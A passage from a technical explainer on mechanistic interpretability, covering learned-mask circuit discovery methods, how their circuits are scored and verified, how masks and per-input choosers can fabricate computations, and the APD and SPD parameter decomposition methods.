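$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l+\varepsilon}{\tau}\right),\qquad m=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s>0.5\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

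Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how sharply it does so. With the standard choice of noise, the gate is open with probability σ(l), which gives a smooth measure of circuit size.

The step from s to m still blocks the gradient, so the method substitutes another one. The forward pass uses m, and the backward pass computes the gradient as if the forward pass had used s. With l = 1, ε = −0.4 and τ = 1, s is about 0.65. The part is fully on in the forward pass, but the gradient for l is computed as though the mask were 0.65 and changing at a rate of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. This trick, the *straight-through estimator*, trains the gate on real on-off circuits, but with an approximate gradient.

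A *hard-concrete* gate, from Louizos and colleagues, does without the substitute. It draws s in a similar way, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 to 1:

$$m=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

Clipping lets the gate be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and between those values the gradient passes normally. With Haider and colleagues' settings, a gate that starts with no preference is fully off in 17% of draws, fully on in 17%, and in between in the other 66%. During training, a circuit can therefore rely on partly open gates, which the final circuit won't have.

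After training, each gate must be rounded to 0 or 1. Haider and colleagues keep a part if its gate is more likely than not to be above zero. With their settings, a gate can pass this cut-off while being fully on in only about 4% of draws. The final circuit then runs that part at full strength, which rarely happened in training. This matters only for gates that finish near the cut-off, but it means the final circuit needs to be scored again after rounding.

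Li and Janson propose a third kind of gate. It is usually exactly 0 or 1, but it sometimes takes a uniformly random value between them, most often when the choice between 0 and 1 is still undecided. Using this gate with counterfactual ablation on IOI, they found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit that did about as well had roughly twice as many edges.

### What the mask has to achieve

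*Subnetwork probing*, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, is the simplest case. It masks single weights, replaces removed weights with zero, and minimises the task loss plus a charge for each weight that is likely to stay:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(m\odot\theta)+\lambda\sum_i P(m_i\neq 0)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight in θ by its own mask. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit, and no property of the network determines the right value.

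*Edge Pruning*, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, uses hard-concrete gates on edges and interchange ablation. If y is a component's normal output and ỹ its output on the corrupted input, an edge with mask z delivers zy + (1 − z)ỹ. The objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}(\text{full model}\,\|\,\text{circuit})+\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

where s is now the fraction of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. The two λ values grow for as long as s falls short of t, so the researcher sets a size instead of guessing a penalty. Gates on edges alone tended to stall with too many edges left. Adding a gate for each component, which cuts all its outgoing edges at once, fixed this.

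On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates and 200 training examples, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in about 46 minutes with 96.6% of the edges removed. ACDC reached 0.92 in more than five hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. Guessing at random between the two names gives about 0.69. Unlike most earlier work, Bhaskar and colleagues scored their circuits on examples that were not used in the search.

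*DiscoGP*, from Yu and colleagues, masks weights and edges with Gumbel-sigmoid gates and zero ablation. Its objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{-\sum_x\log p_m(\hat y\,|\,x)}_{\text{match}}\;+\;\lambda_c\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_x\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{1-m}(y_k\,|\,x)\Big)}_{\text{completeness}}\;+\;\lambda_s\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\,\sigma(l)}_{\text{size}}$$

The match term pushes the circuit to give the full model's preferred answer ŷ. The completeness term is computed on everything outside the circuit, by flipping the mask to 1 − m, and pushes that remainder towards guessing evenly among the K possible answers. The size term is the expected fraction kept, which DiscoGP computes separately for weights and edges and then adds. The completeness term discourages a circuit that leaves a working backup outside. However, it can also be satisfied without finding the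 whole mechanism, because including one component that every task depends on will disable the remainder just as well.

The node-pruning objective of Haider and colleagues combines a KL term, a penalty for each surviving node, and a term that enforces a minimum margin between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. The margin term favors the correct answer regardless of the full model's output, so it can push the circuit's output away from the model's on inputs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

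### How to score the result

*Match to the full model* is either the KL divergence or the difference between the scores the model gives to the right and wrong answers. *Task accuracy* is how often the circuit gets the task right. A circuit can score well on one and poorly on the other. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "not False and True". The circuit's accuracy was 79%, close to the full model's 82%, but it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the inputs.

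The score also depends on which outputs it covers. Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit for one task shouldn't be penalized for its predictions about irrelevant words, so they compute KL only over the task's answers. By that measure, DiscoGP scores 0.02 on IOI. When Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI and computed KL over the whole vocabulary, it scored 6.7, with 93% accuracy. That circuit is fine as a tool for picking the right name of two, but it hardly resembles the model in any other respect, so it's a poor account of what GPT-2 computes after this prompt.

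A circuit can even be more accurate than the full model. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to speech models. They trained a one-layer classifier to identify vowels from the output of Wav2Vec 2.0, and it was right 55% of the time on test data. A circuit with 3% of the weights and under 1% of the edges reached 86%. With a gain that large, the circuit can't be just the computation that the model was already doing. Wei and colleagues suggest that training the mask may adapt the model much as fine-tuning would.

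*Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit by hand, defined it by removing the same parts K from the circuit C and from the full model M and comparing the performance F of what remains:

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|\quad\text{should be small for every }K\subseteq C$$

This catches backups that the circuit leaves out. If a circuit contains only one part of a redundant pair, removing that part breaks the circuit but not the model. There are too many subsets to check, so Yu and colleagues remove the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. A low score suggests that the circuit is complete, but it means little on its own. In their tests, removing ACDC's circuit for IOI left the rest of the model at chance level, with 50.6% accuracy, but the circuit itself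 reached only 51.6%.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, which can be defined precisely in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

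- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one part that it can't lose, as in v₁ to v₅.
- A *locally minimal* circuit can't lose any single part, as in v₁, v₂ and v₃.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit can't lose any group of parts either, as in v₂ and v₄.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest there is, which here is v₁ alone.

Deleting parts one at a time until no further deletion works guarantees only local minimality. In the example, this procedure can stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃, because v₂ and v₃ can be deleted only together. The last two circuits in the list both give the right output on every input and have no parts in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares rival circuits in language models by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits with no parts in common would score zero on this measure.

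All these scores depend on circuit size, which the researcher picks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) therefore scores a method over a range of sizes. At each size it computes the circuit's performance relative to the full model, where 1 means the two perform equally. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

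CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at half the network's size and stays there, while another's rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.4 at half size and then falls steadily to 1 at full size. The first method has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. The second has a better CPR, 0.95, but a worse CMD, about 0.31, because it overshoots the model. Overshooting is common, since many models contain parts that work against the right answer and a method can leave them out. The benchmark's baseline has a CPR of 5.6 on IOI in the language model Gemma-2, according to Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. CMD is the relevant score for learning what the model does, including what it does badly.

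Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the search method was limiting how well circuits matched the model. They replaced the baseline's greedy selection of edges with an exact method that finds the connected circuit with the highest total importance score. Total scores rose considerably, but the circuits matched the model only slightly better, and sometimes worse. They attribute this to the importance scores. Adding up scores for separate edges also ignores how the edges interact, which would produce the same pattern.

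### Recovering a circuit that is already known

None of these scores measures how well a circuit matches the true one, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary model. Bhaskar and colleagues tried Edge Pruning on two transformers with known circuits. A compiler called Tracr had built both by translating short programs directly into weights. One has two layers and outputs the fraction of x's seen so far in a sequence, and the other has three layers and reverses a list. Edge Pruning with zero ablation recovered both circuits exactly.

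This test can rule out methods that fail even in easy cases, but two compiled programs are a very small sample. There is also no reason to expect a compiler to produce the redundancy, backups and interference that make trained networks hard to interpret. The paper also warns that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computations behind them.

### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

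All of these scores come from a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof, using software that can verify statements about a neural network over a whole continuous region of inputs. They prove two kinds of statement about a circuit:

- *Input robustness*: for every input within a small distance of given examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's. The removed parts stay at fixed values, such as zero.
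- *Patching robustness*: on the given examples themselves, the circuit's output stays within δ whichever values the removed parts take, as long as the full model would produce those values on some input in a chosen region.

To prove input robustness, they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the network and the circuit get separate inputs, and the full network supplies the values of the parts missing from the circuit.

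They tested this on small image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they searched for circuits of neurons by deleting one neuron at a time. When they checked only sampled inputs, 19% of the circuits were robust across the whole neighbourhood of their examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figure was 47%. When they required a proof before each deletion, all the circuits were robust by construction. These circuits were a little larger, at about 16 neurons instead of 13 on MNIST, and took around ten minutes each to find instead of a third of a second.

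On MNIST, patching robustness was 58% for circuits found with zeros and 56% for circuits found with means. The proven circuits were slightly smaller than both. So even in a very small network, a circuit that works with one replacement value fails with other realistic values nearly half the time.

The patching guarantee is similar to the any-combination test but not the same. Suppose removed part A contributes k and removed part B contributes −k, where k ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the input. If both are replaced with their values on the same other input, their contributions still sum to zero, so the circuit without them is certified. Removing A alone, or taking A and B from different inputs, would change the output, but the guarantee covers neither case. Hadad and colleagues also consider networks in which any values of separate parts can occur together. In these networks, a circuit with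 both guarantees stays valid whenever more parts are added, provided that the patching region includes the input region. They call this *monotonicity* and prove that deleting parts one at a time then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

The any-combination test has this property because adding a part to the used set only shrinks the range of masks under which the circuit must pass. The joint ablation test lacks it, as the cancelling pair from the last section shows. The circuit passes without A and B but fails when only A is added.

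The proofs cover image classifiers with few parts, and they hold only within small regions around particular images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle anything close to a current language model.

### A perfect score at a single mask

Subnetwork probing, Edge Pruning, DiscoGP and node pruning all use the learned mask itself as the ablation, so their scores measure only the effect of ablating together everything that one mask removes.

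For the cancelling pair, whose output is 2 + 5a − 5b for masks a and b, a circuit without A and B gets a perfect score on that basis. It matches the model exactly. It also looks complete, because the parts outside it output 5 − 5 = 0, so removing the circuit removes the behaviour. And it is smaller than any circuit that includes A or B. But the claim that A and B are unused fails the any-combination test.

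Training can easily arrive at this circuit. If a and b are ordinary continuous masks that both start at 1, and the loss is 25(a − b)² + λ(a + b), the gradient is the same for both. They therefore fall to zero together, and the error stays at zero throughout.

Random gates make this harder, because they sometimes close one gate and leave the other open. If the gates are open with probabilities p and q, the expected squared error is

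$$25\,\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big].$$

When B is almost always on, turning A off worsens performance by nearly 25, and when B is almost always off, turning A on does the same. The two gates therefore tend to stay both on or both off. Noise in training tests some combinations, but both outcomes are stable, and the starting point and the size penalty determine which one training reaches. Once the gates have settled, nearly every draw gives the same mask, and A almost never comes back on without B.

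## Keeping the mask from doing the computation

A masked network can do things the original network could not, even though training a mask leaves the weights unchanged. Gradient descent uses task data to choose which parts to switch off, and that choice can contain a lot of information. Experiments on untrained networks show that a mask can encode an entire solution when there are enough parts to choose from.

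### Masks on untrained networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) froze the random weights of several image classifiers and trained only a mask. They trained each weight's probability of being kept and sampled a new binary mask from these probabilities on every forward pass. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and three classified photographs from CIFAR-10. Random guessing is 10% accurate on either dataset.

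| Network | Weights | Mask on random weights | Mask on random signs, rescaled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 266,000 | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 4.3 million | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 2.4 million | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

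The fourth column shows results for networks in which each weight kept only its random sign, all the weights in a layer had the same size, and the weights left after masking were scaled up to make up for the missing ones. These masks came within about three points of ordinary training on photographs and slightly beat it on digits, though that small lead means little because the figures are the best over a range of mask densities. Random masks on random weights stayed at chance, so the accuracy comes from the choice of mask.

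Deleting parts of a random network can produce a classifier. Suppose an input reaches an output along four parallel paths with random strengths 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. With all four paths on, the total strength is 0.5. But there are 16 ways to switch the paths on or off, and any target between −0.7 and 1.2 lies within 0.1 of one of the resulting totals. A mask over many random paths can therefore approximate a trained weight without changing the random weights themselves.

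Zhou and colleagues based their view that "masking is training" on an experiment with ordinary pruning. They trained a network, pruned the weights that had ended up small, reset the others to their initial random values, and trained again. This worked better when they fixed the pruned weights at zero than when they fixed them at their initial values. They then zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training and kept the other pruned weights at their initial values. This worked about as well as zeroing all the pruned weights when they pruned lightly, and better when they pruned heavily. Zeroing seems to help because it moves weights in the direction that training was already taking them.

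Later work made the masks more powerful. Ramanujan and colleagues, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), were the first to match a dense trained network using only a mask on random weights. *Signing the Supermask* (2022) also lets the mask flip a weight's sign, and reports 97.1% accuracy for a fully connected network that kept only about 5% of its weights. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) describes how to learn thousands of tasks using a separate mask for each on the same random weights. Whatever is specific to a task therefore has to be in its mask.

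An on-off mask over the 266,000 weights of the MNIST network takes 266,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, to store. Zhou and colleagues point out that the whole classifier can be reconstructed from the mask and the random seed, which contains no information about digits. Masks that keep very few parts contain less information, but still a good deal. The circuit of 1,041 edges that Edge Pruning selected from about 3.9 million in CodeLlama-13B takes about 14,000 bits to specify.

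The accuracies in the table are for held-out test images, so these masks had learned rules that generalise rather than merely memorising their training examples. But a mask that scores well on held-out data may still implement a rule that the original network never used.

### Repeating the search on a random network

One control is to train the same kind of mask on a network with random weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, which introduced subnetwork probing as a way to test which linguistic properties a pretrained language encoder represents. They compared their masks with a more conventional probe, a small neural network trained on the encoder's output. The masks did better than the conventional probe on the pretrained encoder and worse on a random one. This suggests that the masks were better at detecting properties the encoder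 already represented and less able to learn the task themselves.

Subnetwork probing trains a classification head along with the mask, and the head can learn part of the task itself. Conmy and colleagues (2023) did not train a head when they compared subnetwork probing with ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Scoring a mask on the model's own output avoids the problem because it requires no new head.

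In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained masks to look for subnetworks that perform one part of a composite task, then repeated the mask training on randomly initialised models. They explain that if random models gave the same results, the subnetworks' behaviour would not be evidence of what the base model had learned.

The control is most informative when the random network does well, because a good score on the trained network is then no evidence of an existing mechanism. When the random network does badly, a good score on the trained network may still not reflect an existing mechanism. A trained network has parts that are much more useful than a random network's, and a mask can combine them into a computation that the full model doesn't perform. The speech circuits of Wei and colleagues, which were far more accurate than the model they came from, are probably an example.

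A tougher control would keep the trained weights and train the mask on a task the model can't do. A high score would show that the mask can build new behaviour out of the model's real parts. Both controls need the same kinds of parts, size penalty and amount of training as the main experiment, because a mask that can keep more parts or train for longer has more opportunity to create behaviour the model lacks.

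### A new mask for every input

Each of these masks stays the same for every input, so although a mask can create a new computation, the network's own layers still have to carry it out.

Parameter decomposition uses a new mask for each input, and in a language model for each position in the text. The function that computes these masks, the *chooser*, has access to the input or to the network's activations, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of subcomponents. A mask can hold far more information than this requires. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so about 16 bits are enough to identify the next one, while specifying which 205 of roughly 10,000 subcomponents are in use takes about 1,400 bits.

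A small example shows how a chooser can do the computation in place of the network's real mechanism. Suppose a network has a mechanism R whose output y is +1 on some inputs and −1 on others. The decomposition also contains two invented parts: A, which always adds +1, and B, which always adds −1. A and B sum to zero, so R, A and B together still give y, and the decomposition is parameter-faithful. The chooser labels only A as used when y is +1 and only B when y is −1, so it never labels R as used.

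With the unused parts removed, the output is exactly right on every input, and the explanation is as sparse as possible, with one part per input. But R, which computes the whole output in the real network, is missing from the explanation, and the sign now comes from the chooser. A fixed mask can't supply the sign, because keeping only A gives +1 on every input, including those where y is −1.

The chooser can also be simple. If it can read R's output among the network's activations, it only has to copy the sign. Training may even favor the invented explanation over the accurate one. If the network really used 50 parts to compute y, training would penalize the accurate explanation for 50 used parts per input, but the invented one for only one.

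The any-combination test exposes the trick by turning supposedly unused parts back on. On an input where y is +1, A stays on while R and B can take any masks r and b from 0 to 1, so the output is 1 + r − b:

| R | B | Output (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 |
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 2 |
| Off | On | 0 |

The permitted outputs range from 0 to 2, although the correct answer is always 1. A joint ablation test would cover only the first two rows, because it compares the reduced network with the full one.

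The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe takes this trick to its limit. Each training input x has its own invented component θₓ, which counts as used only on x, and the filler never counts as used:

$$f(x;\theta_x)=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{filler}}=\theta-\sum_x\theta_x$$

The function that chooses the mask only has to identify which training example it has been given, so nothing guarantees that any of the components will be right on a new input.

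Random masks detect anything this extreme. Suppose the network is linear with a single output, and that on some input x, each of 1,000 components for other inputs adds either 1 or −1 at random, while the filler cancels their total. If every unused part gets an independent random mask, the mean squared error is about 167, so the output is typically off by about 13, and with the worst masks it is off by about 500. A more realistic danger is a decomposition that is mostly faithful but includes smaller tricks of the same kind.

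### Can the chooser be as powerful as it likes?

The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues selected components with a fixed rule instead of a trained chooser. It used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output and kept those with the highest scores. Such a rule can do very little of the network's computation itself. The score measures the size of an effect but not its sign, so in the example above, R, A and B all score 1 on every input, and the rule can't pick the part with the right sign.

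They were optimistic about replacing gradients with learned masks, but a reader of the paper argued that people who use learned masks to look for circuits can find mechanisms that don't correspond to the model's own, and that the same thing would plausibly happen here. Bushnaq replied that this might not be a problem, because the paper defines an inactive component so strictly. He argued that if training at least approximately checks the strict condition, the function that picks the masks can be arbitrarily expressive, since the reduced network can't rely on the mask to do any useful computation.

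The reply is right when the strict condition holds exactly. Switching on extra parts then never changes the output, so a group of inputs can share one mask that keeps every part any of them uses. Because this mask is the same for every input in the group, it can't be what makes their outputs differ. The sign trick fails here because its shared mask, which keeps A and B and drops R, gives an output of 0 on every input.

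Bushnaq also argued that requiring the components to sum to the original weights stops the method from creating ever narrower parts, as a transcoder can. That constraint is too weak by itself because a filler can always make up the difference, which the strict condition prevents.

In practice, the later methods check only a sample of the permitted masks, and only to within a tolerance, so the argument has two gaps.

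Random sampling can miss an unfaithful explanation that is spread over many small parts. Suppose we cut each of R, A and B into 100 equal slices and label all of A's slices as used when y is +1. The faithful explanation would also use 100 slices, so this one is just as sparse. The output under random masks is now 1 plus the average of 100 random numbers minus the average of another 100. Both averages are nearly always close to ½, so the mean squared error is only about 0.0017, compared with 0.17 before the cut. But turning all of B's slices on and all of R's off still gives 0 instead of 1. That squared error is 600 times the average, and random sampling will essentially never find the mask that produces it.

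Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about their own earlier method. Random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst error when the loss is above zero, as it essentially always is. Random masks would be enough with infinitely many samples and a loss of exactly zero. When they trained without an adversary, they found permitted masks that made the output worse than random.

The other gap comes from the test's tolerance. Suppose R contributes only ±0.1 to the output, and A and B shrink to match. The worst squared error of the sign trick is then 0.01, so a test that accepts errors of that size will pass the trick even after trying every mask. The tolerance limits how many such tricks can be used at once, because ten of them could push the output the same way and produce an error of 1. But it doesn't protect any single mechanism whose effect is smaller than the tolerance.

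For a real model, Bushnaq and colleagues say it is trivial in practice to get almost perfect output from the used parts alone by training for that directly. They left this objective out of their training loss because a good score on it wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

Their results also don't show the pattern that the sign trick would produce, in which the output is perfect when only the used parts are on and gets worse when unused parts are partly on. In their decomposition, the cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error, 2.71 for the original model) was 2.99 when the importance values themselves served as masks, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.72 with every subcomponent on. The loss got closer to the original model's as more of the supposedly unused parts were turned on. This is some evidence against large-scale cheating, but it can't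 exclude small or well-hidden tricks. It was also partly to be expected, because they trained with random masks and not with the importance values as masks.

### How large the chooser has become

In the 2025 method, according to Goodfire, each subcomponent had its own small importance function. Christensen and Smith (2025) then adapted the importance function to sequences in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the separate functions with a single transformer that computes all the importance values together.

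At each position in the text, this importance network takes the activations that enter each of the 24 weight matrices under study, normalises them, and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers, which it projects down to 2,048. The result passes through eight transformer layers, each with 16 attention heads and a feedforward width of 8,192. A final matrix produces one value for each of the 38,912 subcomponents, clamped between 0 and 1.

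These dimensions determine the number of weights, ignoring biases and other small terms:

| Part of the importance network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Attention | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134 million |
| Feedforward | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268 million |
| Output projection | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

The 24 masked matrices contain 28.3 million weights. The network that chooses the mask is about 19 times as large as these matrices combined and eight times as large as the whole language model, including its vocabulary tables.

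The importance network also has access to more information than any single layer of the model. It takes input from early and late layers together, so when it scores an early subcomponent's importance, it can use most of what the model computes afterward. Its attention also runs in both directions, while the language model's covers only earlier tokens, so at any position the importance network has access to the token that the model has to predict.

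There are legitimate reasons to give the chooser access to later tokens and layers. A subcomponent that stores information about an opening bracket may matter only because the model uses that information several tokens later, so whether it is safe to remove depends on the later text. An early subcomponent's contribution may also not survive the layers after it, and the chooser can predict this better with access to those layers. But that access is also what a chooser would need to compute the answer and encode it in the mask.

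Bushnaq and colleagues call the chooser's architecture relatively simple for the task and suspect that a more sophisticated one would predict importance better, so they aren't trying to weaken it. This is consistent with Bushnaq's earlier reply, but it means that the restraint on the chooser, a very capable network, comes almost entirely from the masks used in training. The chooser also affects what counts as a short explanation, because the figure of 205 used subcomponents per position doesn't include the 539 million weights that determine which ones are used.

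### Safeguards and their costs

For a fixed mask, using fewer and larger parts gives the mask less capacity to do the computation itself. A mask over the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small holds at most 156 bits, compared with about 14,000 for the CodeLlama circuit. However, such a mask shows nothing about what happens inside each head or layer. A more detailed mask can be tested by training the same kind of mask on a random network, but this requires another full training run and gives a clear result only when the random network succeeds.

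One simple precaution for per-input masks is to keep them between 0 and 1. The 2025 method let importance values go slightly below zero, which reverses a part instead of removing it, much as the signed masks on random networks do. Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. After they prevented negative masks, subcomponents mostly stopped splitting spuriously under a strong sparsity penalty.

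Another easy precaution is to include the leftover weights in the test. Bushnaq and colleagues define the leftover as the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and always give it an importance of zero. Its mask therefore varies like that of any other unused part, so the leftover can't cancel the subcomponents undetected. They also penalise its size. The penalty's strength needs some tuning, but they report that the exact value isn't critical.

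Training on random masks requires at least one extra pass through the model at each step, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single random draw per step worked about as well as several. Adversarial masks expose failures that random masks miss, but they require more compute. In the 2026 run, each training step included three updates to the adversary's masks, each with its own gradient calculation. The adversary's learning rate was also one of the three settings that usually needed the most tuning.

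Borrowing masks from other inputs is a way to check a finished decomposition with less computation. A researcher can take the parts that the chooser labels as used on one input, add those it labels as used on another, and see whether the output on the first input changes. Each comparison needs one pass through the model and no training. In the sliced version of the sign trick, borrowing from an input where y is −1 turns on all of B's slices together, so the output falls from 1 to 0 on the first comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest something similar to improve their adversary, which could concentrate on combinations of parts that other inputs in the same batch use. However, borrowed masks never turn on a part that the chooser labels as unused on every input, so this check can't detect when two such parts cancel each other.

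Another option is to restrict the chooser, for instance by making it small or hiding later tokens from it. A restricted chooser would be less able to compute answers, but also less able to predict which parts are safe to remove. Where it couldn't predict this well, it would have to label more parts as used or damage the output more. A worse score from a restricted chooser would therefore be hard to interpret, because the larger chooser could have scored better by computing answers or by making better predictions.

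## Decomposing weights with attributions and random ablation

The first two parameter decomposition methods differ mainly in how they choose which parts of a network are needed for a given input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues, uses gradient scores. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from Bushnaq and colleagues, trains predictors of causal importance and checks them with random masks. The two overlapping groups tested their methods on networks small enough that they expected to know the correct decomposition, though for one of those networks that expectation now looks doubtful.

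### The three losses in APD

APD starts with C components, each as large as the whole network, and trains them to minimise the sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i\Big(\theta_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\underbrace{D\Big(f(x;\theta),\,f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big)}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p}_{\text{simplicity}}$$

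The faithfulness loss makes the components sum to the original weights θ. In the minimality loss, s_c(x) is 1 for the components selected on input x and 0 for the rest, and D measures how far the selected components' output is from the original model's. This loss only tests joint ablation, where all the unselected components are removed at once, so by itself it would let components that cancel each other out pass.

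The simplicity loss favours components of low rank. Every matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, and its singular values λ measure their sizes. The example matrix W has singular values of 4 for the sum piece and 2 for the difference piece. When p is below 1, the loss penalises one large piece less than two small ones with the same total size. At p = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for one piece of size 4 and about 2.8 for two pieces of size 2.

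Braun and colleagues derive the last two losses from the principle that the best description of a network is the shortest. The description for one input lists the components in use, with log₂C bits to identify each one among C components and α bits for each of its ranks. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and α is 5. Two rank-one components that are each used on 10% of inputs take 15 bits per use, or an average of 3 bits per input for the pair. Merged into one rank-two component, they take 20 bits whenever either is needed. If both are needed on 8% of inputs, the merged component is used on 12% and takes an average of 2.4 bits per input, so merging is better. If both are needed on only 2%, the merged component is used on 18% and takes an average of 3.6 bits, so keeping them separate is better. The boundaries between components therefore depend partly on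 α, which the researcher chooses.

### Scoring components with gradients

To choose which components to keep, APD estimates how much the network's d outputs would change if each component were missing:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum is the gradient estimate of the component's effect on one output, and the score is the root mean square over all outputs. For a purely linear network such as W, the estimate is exact, and the score is the size of the component's own contribution:

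| Piece | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum piece | 4 | 0 |
| Difference piece | 0 | 2 |
| P | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 4 |

If APD keeps one component per input, the split into sum and difference gives the right output for both inputs. The nonsense decomposition into P, Q and F gets (1, 1) right, because P scores highest. But on (1, −1), P and F tie for the highest score, and Q, which gives the right answer, scores lowest. Keeping either P or F produces a large error. The scoring rule can therefore rule out a lookup table that would pass the minimality loss if the mask were chosen freely.

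The accuracy of the attribution scores depends on the gradients, which are zero for a redundant pair and unreliable when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves, because if the wrong component scores highest, training then adjusts that component to produce the right output.

APD applies its cut-off across a whole batch of inputs (*batch top-k*), keeping an average of k components per input, so one input can use three components and another none. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to reproduce activations inside the network, because components can produce the right output through the wrong computation. They didn't want to match every activation, because theory predicts that unused components leave a little noise that later nonlinearities remove.

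### What APD found in toy models

The toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues packs five features into two dimensions with a matrix of five columns. When only the third feature is present, only the third column matters, so Braun and colleagues treated the five columns as the model's mechanisms. APD found components that pointed almost exactly along the columns but were about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, the components were about 6% too short.

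A one-weight example shows how this shrinkage can arise. If the right weight is 1 and the component has weight s, the combined loss might be (1 − s)² + αs, which is lowest at s = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the component settles at 0.9. The components must still sum to 1 to be faithful, so the remaining 0.1 has to go into another component that is unrelated to the feature.

The right k was also hard to find. In the small model, each of the five features is present 5% of the time, so an average of 0.25 features is active per input, but the k used was 0.211. In the larger model, an average of two features is active, but the k used was 1. A lower k may have worked because features can be active at strengths close to zero. Even a researcher who wrote the data generator can't calculate k directly from it, and nobody has a generator for ordinary text.

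Braun and colleagues then built a *compressed computation* model, meant to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time at a value between −1 and 1, and must return x + ReLU(x) for each input. The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50.

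On the network used to test parameter linearity, APD started with 130 components, since some stop being selected during training. It found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons as the network does for that function. Removing a random half of the components changed the output little if those responsible for the active inputs were kept, and raised the error sharply if they weren't. But some runs that kept them also had high errors, because some components had taken on part of a second function.

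The choice of k determined which kind of mixing occurred:

- At k = 1.28, APD selects 28% more components than there are active features. For some features, the extra places led it to spread one function over several components, and keeping only one of them gave a large error.
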